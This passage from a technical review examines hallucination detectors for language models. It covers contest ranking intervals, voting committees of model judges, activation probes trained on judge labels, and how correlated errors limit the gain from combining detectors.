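Vázquez and colleagues also warn that the SHROOM-Visions rankings are unstable. In English, the 95% interval for TÜRKSAT's rank by IoU runs from first to seventh place, and its IoU score could be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.58.

These intervals seem too wide for a test set of 1,201 responses. The flag-nothing baseline scores either 0 or 1 on each response, so its sampling error is easy to calculate. With a mean of 0.155, its 95% interval should run from about 0.13 to 0.18, but the published one runs from 0.07 to 0.25. An interval that wide would fit a sample of about 60 responses. The organisers may have drawn small subsets instead of resampling the full test set, in which case the ranking is more stable than their intervals suggest. TÜRKSAT's lead of 0.04 over Ehsan and colleagues in English may well be real, but gaps of 0.01 would remain doubtful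 even with narrower intervals.

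## Studies that compare detectors with one another

Contest rankings and most other research on marking spans compare each detector with human annotators. Published IoUs between two hallucination detectors are hard to find. The closest figure may come from Shi and colleagues, whose two labelling models marked exactly the same words in 83% of short answers about images, though both models were given a reference answer.

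Researchers often already have the data to compare detectors with one another. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, had four language models mark errors in the same translations. They calculated the overlap between human annotators, and between each model and the humans, but not between the models. *LLMs as Span Annotators* compares six models with people, and anyone could use its more than 40,000 released model and human annotations to calculate the overlap between the models.

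An intersection-over-union calculation should locate each flagged span by its quoted text. When Almaghout and colleagues instead used the position numbers that the models gave, at least 80% of the spans didn't match the quotations.

### Five judges and a vote table

The most detailed evidence on overlap between detectors comes from Ehsan and colleagues, whose entry in SHROOM-Visions used five models as judges, each of which read both the image and the answer. Four were fine-tuned versions of Gemma-4, Mistral-Small, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.6. The fifth was Gemma-4 without fine-tuning, which was given six annotated examples similar to the case it was judging. Each judge copied the answer and tagged unsupported text with a confidence of about 0.33, 0.67 or 1.

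The committee keeps each character that at least two judges flagged. A character's probability is the sum of those judges' confidences divided by five, the total number of judges. If two judges flag "Vienna" with confidences of 0.67 and 1, its probability is 0.33. Dividing by the number of votes would give a phrase that one judge flagged with certainty the same probability as a phrase that all five flagged with certainty.

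Ehsan and colleagues published how many characters received each number of votes, and how many of the three human annotators marked those characters on average. The two percentage columns below are calculated from their table. A "mark" is one character marked by one annotator.

| Judges flagging the character | Characters | Share of all flagged characters | Mean number of annotators | Share of all human marks |
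|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 633,649 | none | 0.11 | 45% |
| 1 | 86,999 | 68% | 0.45 | 26% |
| 2 | 19,838 | 16% | 0.74 | 10% |
| 3 | 9,171 | 7% | 1.21 | 7% |
| 4 | 5,968 | 5% | 1.54 | 6% |
| 5 | 5,260 | 4% | 2.07 | 7% |

At least one judge flagged 127,236 characters. Only one judge flagged 68% of these, and all five flagged 4%.

The table can also be used to calculate an IoU between judges, which the paper doesn't report. Five judges form ten pairs. A character flagged by two judges counts toward the overlap of one pair and the union of seven, because the other three pairs include neither judge. Summed over all characters, the overlaps total 135,759 characters and the unions 681,681, so the pooled IoU over the ten pairs is 0.20. The judges flagged 5.4% of the text on average, and two detectors that each flagged that much independently would have an IoU of about 0.03.

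The human annotators may not have agreed with one another any better than an IoU of 0.20. Of the characters that at least one of the three annotators marked, 80% to 86% were marked by only one. Depending on how many of the remaining characters were marked by two annotators and how many by all three, the pooled IoU between annotators is between 0.07 and 0.27.

One judge may also flag far more than the rest, which the average would not show. In the most extreme case, where a single judge made every lone flag and otherwise flagged only what all five agreed on, the other four would have a pooled IoU of 0.52 with one another. This remains possible because the vote table doesn't show which judges made the lone flags. The Gemma-4 judge without fine-tuning is a plausible candidate for heavy flagging, since all of its examples contained at least three hallucinated spans.

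### Are lone flags worth keeping?

The rank correlation between the judges' votes and the annotators' marks was 0.39 across characters and 0.51 across whole answers. Agreement among these judges is therefore a moderately good guide to what people mark.

Lone flags are much less reliable than unanimous ones, but people still marked the characters under them about four times as often as characters that no judge flagged. Lone flags also contain about 39,000 human marks, compared with about 46,000 on characters flagged by two or more judges, though lone flags cover more than twice as much text. Someone who wanted to miss as few errors as possible would keep the lone flags.

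An intermediate rule gave the best contest score. The table gives averages over the four languages, calculated from the published results on the labelled test data.

| Detector | Mean IoU | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Committee, at least one vote | 0.411 | 0.468 |
| Committee, at least two votes | 0.449 | 0.505 |
| Committee, at least three votes | 0.428 | 0.487 |
| Committee, at least four votes | 0.396 | 0.451 |
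| Best single judge (fine-tuned Gemma-4) | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| Best probe (on Qwen3-VL-8B) | 0.416 | 0.446 |

With a requirement of two votes, the committee flags 40,237 characters, almost exactly as many as the average judge (40,872). Its advantage therefore comes from which text it flags rather than how much. An average of 1.14 annotators marked each character it flags, compared with 0.95 for the average judge. Requiring a third vote would discard half of the flagged text and a third of the human marks in it, which hurts in a contest where one annotator's mark is enough to put a character in the reference.

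Ehsan and colleagues chose the two-vote rule on this same test data, which could have inflated its score. But it again scored best on the contest's unseen answers, by a larger margin (a mean IoU of 0.494 against 0.457 for three votes). Three votes might well have scored higher in a contest with a majority reference, like Mu-SHROOM.

The committee's gain over the best single judge is only 0.023. When Ehsan and colleagues scored each type of error separately, a single judge had a higher IoU than the committee on four of the five types. Mistral-Small, which had the lowest overall IoU, was the best on the small "other" category. A vote can discard correct flags from a judge that is weak overall but good at one kind of error.

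About 45% of the human marks fall on characters that none of the five judges flagged. Some of those marks are probably one annotator's overlong highlight, but no rule for combining the judges' votes could recover the rest.

### Adding probes to the committee

Ehsan and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The simplest version classified each token of the answer separately. Giving the probe access to a compressed version of the image improved it considerably. Later versions also predicted where hallucinated spans start and end, and whether the answer contains any hallucination.

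The best probe had a slightly lower average IoU than the best judge, but it needs only one pass through one model, while the committee needs five. Although probes work very differently from judges, adding them to the committee brought no overall improvement. Ehsan and colleagues attribute this to a high correlation between the errors of the probes and those of the other detectors, but they don't give a figure for the correlation.

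Their explanation is plausible. The probes and four of the judges learned from the same human annotations, and two of those judges belong to the Qwen family, as do both of the models that the probes read. But the voting rule could also explain the result. If the probes were added as extra voters and a phrase still needed only two votes, each addition made it easier for a doubtful phrase to get enough votes, so even a useful detector could lower the score. Measuring the IoU between the probes' false alarms and the judges' would distinguish the two explanations.

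### Probes that learned from a judge

Some probes resemble a judge because they were trained on its labels. Obeso and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to find the entities in long answers and label each as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. They counted the last two as hallucinated, so when the search failed to confirm a true but obscure fact, they trained the probe to flag facts like it.

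In one of several checks on the labels, a human annotator independently looked up 50 of the labelled spans and agreed with 84% of the labels. With so few spans, the true agreement rate could easily be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The check covered only spans that Claude had picked out, so it couldn't reveal errors that Claude had missed.

In a second check to address that gap, the researchers paraphrased Wikipedia passages, had a language model insert known errors, and ran the labelling process on 100 of the results. The process detected 729 of the 904 inserted errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the items taken from unaltered text. Claude correctly labelled every inserted error it picked out, so all the misses were errors it never picked out.

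At these rates, many labels would be wrong when most of a text is correct. If 20 of 100 items in an answer are hallucinated, the process would flag about 16 of those and about 13 of the 80 correct ones, so more than 40% of its flags would be false alarms. Obeso and colleagues expect real hallucinations to be harder to check than altered Wikipedia text, which would make the labels even less accurate.

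The effect of Claude's labeling errors depends on whether they are random or systematic. A probe can't predict random errors, so it tends to learn the underlying pattern and may end up more accurate than its labels. If the errors are systematic, as with obscure facts, the probe can learn them. It will then seem more accurate than it is when Claude also labels the test data, because those labels contain the same errors.

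In a third check, Obeso and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with the larger Claude Opus 4 as the annotator of 224 test answers. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated item a higher score than a randomly chosen non-hallucinated one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probe for Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.933 with one set of labels and 0.941 with the other. The researchers conclude that the labels are robust to the choice of annotator. However, both annotators come from the same company and may make the same mistakes, and the comparison doesn't show how often they flagged the same spans.

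The best evidence that these probes learned more than Claude's labeling habits comes from mathematics problems, where the test labels depend on known answers. The strongest probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of 0.875 on these problems, even though the probes had no training on mathematics. But the test only measures how well a probe separates correct whole solutions from incorrect ones, so it doesn't show that the probe marks the right span for the right reason.

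Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, built a similar system at the company Goodfire. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out factual claims in answers by Gemma-3-12B and checked them on the web. The team trained one probe to find the claims and another to predict Gemini's verdicts. Measured against those verdicts, the probes in use, with a fixed cut-off, had a precision of 0.85 to 0.88 and a recall of 0.56 to 0.61.

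The researchers then used related probes to train Gemma to correct itself, and report 58% fewer hallucinations, again using Gemini to count them. They acknowledge that most labels are "internally consistent by construction", because training and evaluation share the same prompts and tools. They also checked more than 500 random examples by hand, repeating the web searches and examining the boundaries of the claims. This sample is much larger than Obeso and colleagues' 50 spans, but the researchers don't report how often their manual checks agreed with Gemini's labels, so the accuracy of those labels is unknown.

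### Errors that detectors miss together

There is little span-level evidence on whether detectors miss the same errors, and most of it concerns translation. In the study by Almaghout and colleagues, two human annotators agreed with each other on punctuation errors with an F1 of 0.28, while each of the four models scored between 0.02 and 0.06 against the humans. On untranslated text, the humans scored 0.12 and all four models scored 0. The models may all miss such errors, but these scores also require matching error types, so a model that marked the right word under another label would get no credit.

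Studies of whole answers provide stronger evidence. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats. They took a model's wrong answer to a question, sampled 15 more answers with some randomness, and called the error self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer errors of other kinds.

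They then tested four kinds of detector on self-consistent errors and on the other errors. The table shows the mean AUC, calculated from their results, over four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Other errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy (how much sampled answers differ in meaning) | 0.88 | 0.46 |
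| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy's performance collapsed partly by definition, because it measures variation between answers and Tan and colleagues selected errors that don't vary. The results for the other three detectors are more informative, because those detectors never compare samples and still did worse. Two such detectors could agree in not flagging an error simply because the model is confident in it.

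*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) uses this idea to predict which detectors will catch which errors, based on whether the model repeats its wrong answer and how probable its tokens are.

| | Wrong answer changes between samples | Same wrong answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Consistency check or judge | Judge only |
| Low token probability | Consistency check, token probability or judge | Token probability or judge |

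Even a judge can fail if it learned the same misconception as the model that wrote the answer, so Chauhan recommends using a judge that was trained independently.

Chauhan tested the prediction on short answers from three models. For each of four datasets, Chauhan chose the best detector of each family and counted how often two of them gave different verdicts on wrong answers. On trivia questions answered by Gemini-2.5-Flash, a token-probability detector and a judge differed on 57% of the wrong answers. In each of those cases exactly one of the two caught the error, so flagging every answer that either detector flagged would catch at least 57% of the errors, but it would also combine their false alarms.

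The disagreements often occurred where Chauhan predicted. On questions about people and places answered by Llama-3-8B, 72% of the disagreements between the consistency check and the judge involved answers that the model repeated, which a consistency check is expected to miss. Chauhan points out that comparing the consistency check with the token-probability detector can't test the theory in the same way, because their scores define the four groups.

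GPT-4o invented answers to about 91% of the questions that had no possible answer. The consistency check and the judge gave the same verdict on 96% of these invented answers, but their AUCs were 0.50 and 0.53, where 0.50 is chance. The consistency check looked for exact repeats and gave every answer the same score, so it could not separate invented answers from the rest. Chauhan's groups place all the answers on its "consistent" side, so it passed every one, and the judge must have passed about 96% of the invented answers too. The agreement rate is high because neither detector's verdicts depended on what the answers said.

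### A shortcut that several detectors could share

Detectors can also agree because they respond to the same irrelevant feature. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues investigated this on RAGTruth in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), again using verdicts on whole responses. RAGTruth combines three tasks with very different hallucination rates. For Llama-2-7B, 86% of descriptions of structured data contain hallucinations, compared with 52% of answers to questions and 46% of summaries.

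One study tested a deliberately naive classifier that labels a response as hallucinated if the task was to describe structured data, and as free of hallucinations otherwise, without reading the response itself. Its AUC was 0.71, close to the 0.73 and 0.75 of two versions of ReDeEP, a leading detector based on a model's internal activity. It slightly beat one supervised method that also uses activations (0.70) and matched another (0.71).

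Within single tasks, where the shortcut doesn't help, the token-level version of ReDeEP had an AUC of 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on structured data. Dubanowska and colleagues also found that a simple probe could identify the structured-data task perfectly from the model's activations, because that task's prompts contain data in a distinctive format. Detectors that read activations could therefore use the shortcut, though this doesn't prove that any particular one does. When the researchers trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on a different dataset, most performed close to chance.

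Two detectors can seem similar just because both flag responses from the same task more often. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of responses from the three tasks, and each detector flags 80% of the structured-data responses and 10% of the others, choosing independently within each task. Their IoU over flagged responses would be 0.49. The chance formula, applied to their overall flagging rate of one third, gives only 0.20, so the detectors would seem to agree far more than expected by chance. Calculating the IoU and its baseline separately for each task would correct this.

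Span scores are less exposed to this shortcut, because a detector can't identify the wrong words from the task alone. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend testing detectors on the incorrect part of an answer, and knew of no detector based purely on activations that had been tested that way on RAGTruth. But span detectors may use other shortcuts, such as tending to flag names and numbers. Ehsan and colleagues say it's unclear whether their probes reveal how hallucinations arise or only pick up surface features of the language.

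### When does a second detector help?

A second detector helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first, but language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, so two models that both chose a wrong option at random would choose the same one a third of the time. When two related Llama models were both wrong, they chose the same option 97% of the time. Models tended to agree more on wrong answers if they came from the same company, shared a design, or were more accurate. A committee of the best available models may therefore be less diverse than it appears.

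*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which the study takes as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. I doubt this figure means much, because at least one of 15 random guesses among four options would be correct 98.7% of the time.

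Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This is compatible with the multiple-choice studies, despite the apparent conflict, because those studies measure how often models make the same mistake when both are wrong, while Tan and colleagues also count questions that the second model answers correctly. A stronger model may correctly answer many of the questions that a weaker one gets wrong. Tan and colleagues' measure is usually more relevant to a detector.

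They used this difference to build a better detector. A second model reads the first model's answer, and a separate probe reads the second model's activations. The final score is

score = (1 − λ) × s_M + λ × s_V

where s_M is the score from the probe on the model that wrote the answer, s_V is the score from the probe on the second model, and λ is a weight chosen on validation data. For probes trained on the other set of questions, this raised the mean AUC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83.

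Part of that gain comes from using a better detector rather than from combining two. On science questions answered by Qwen2.5-7B, the original probe had an AUC of 0.825. A probe on Llama3.1-70B scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 when combined with the original. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weight for the second probe was 1, so the original probe contributed nothing to the combined score.

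The clearest sign that diversity helps comes from two small models whose probes each had an AUC of 0.813 alone. Adding the one from the Llama family raised the AUC to 0.845, while adding the one from Qwen's own family raised it to 0.836. The difference is small and comes from one set of questions, but it is what the work on correlated errors would predict.

Combining detectors can't help when none of them has a signal. On the unanswerable questions, Chauhan tried different weights for the consistency, probability and judge scores, and the AUC always stayed between 0.41 and 0.61. Chauhan suggests sending such questions to a system that declines to answer or searches for documents, before any detector scores the response. A probe on an early layer of Llama-3-8B had a weak signal, with an AUC of 0.63, but a probe on the final layer did no better than chance.
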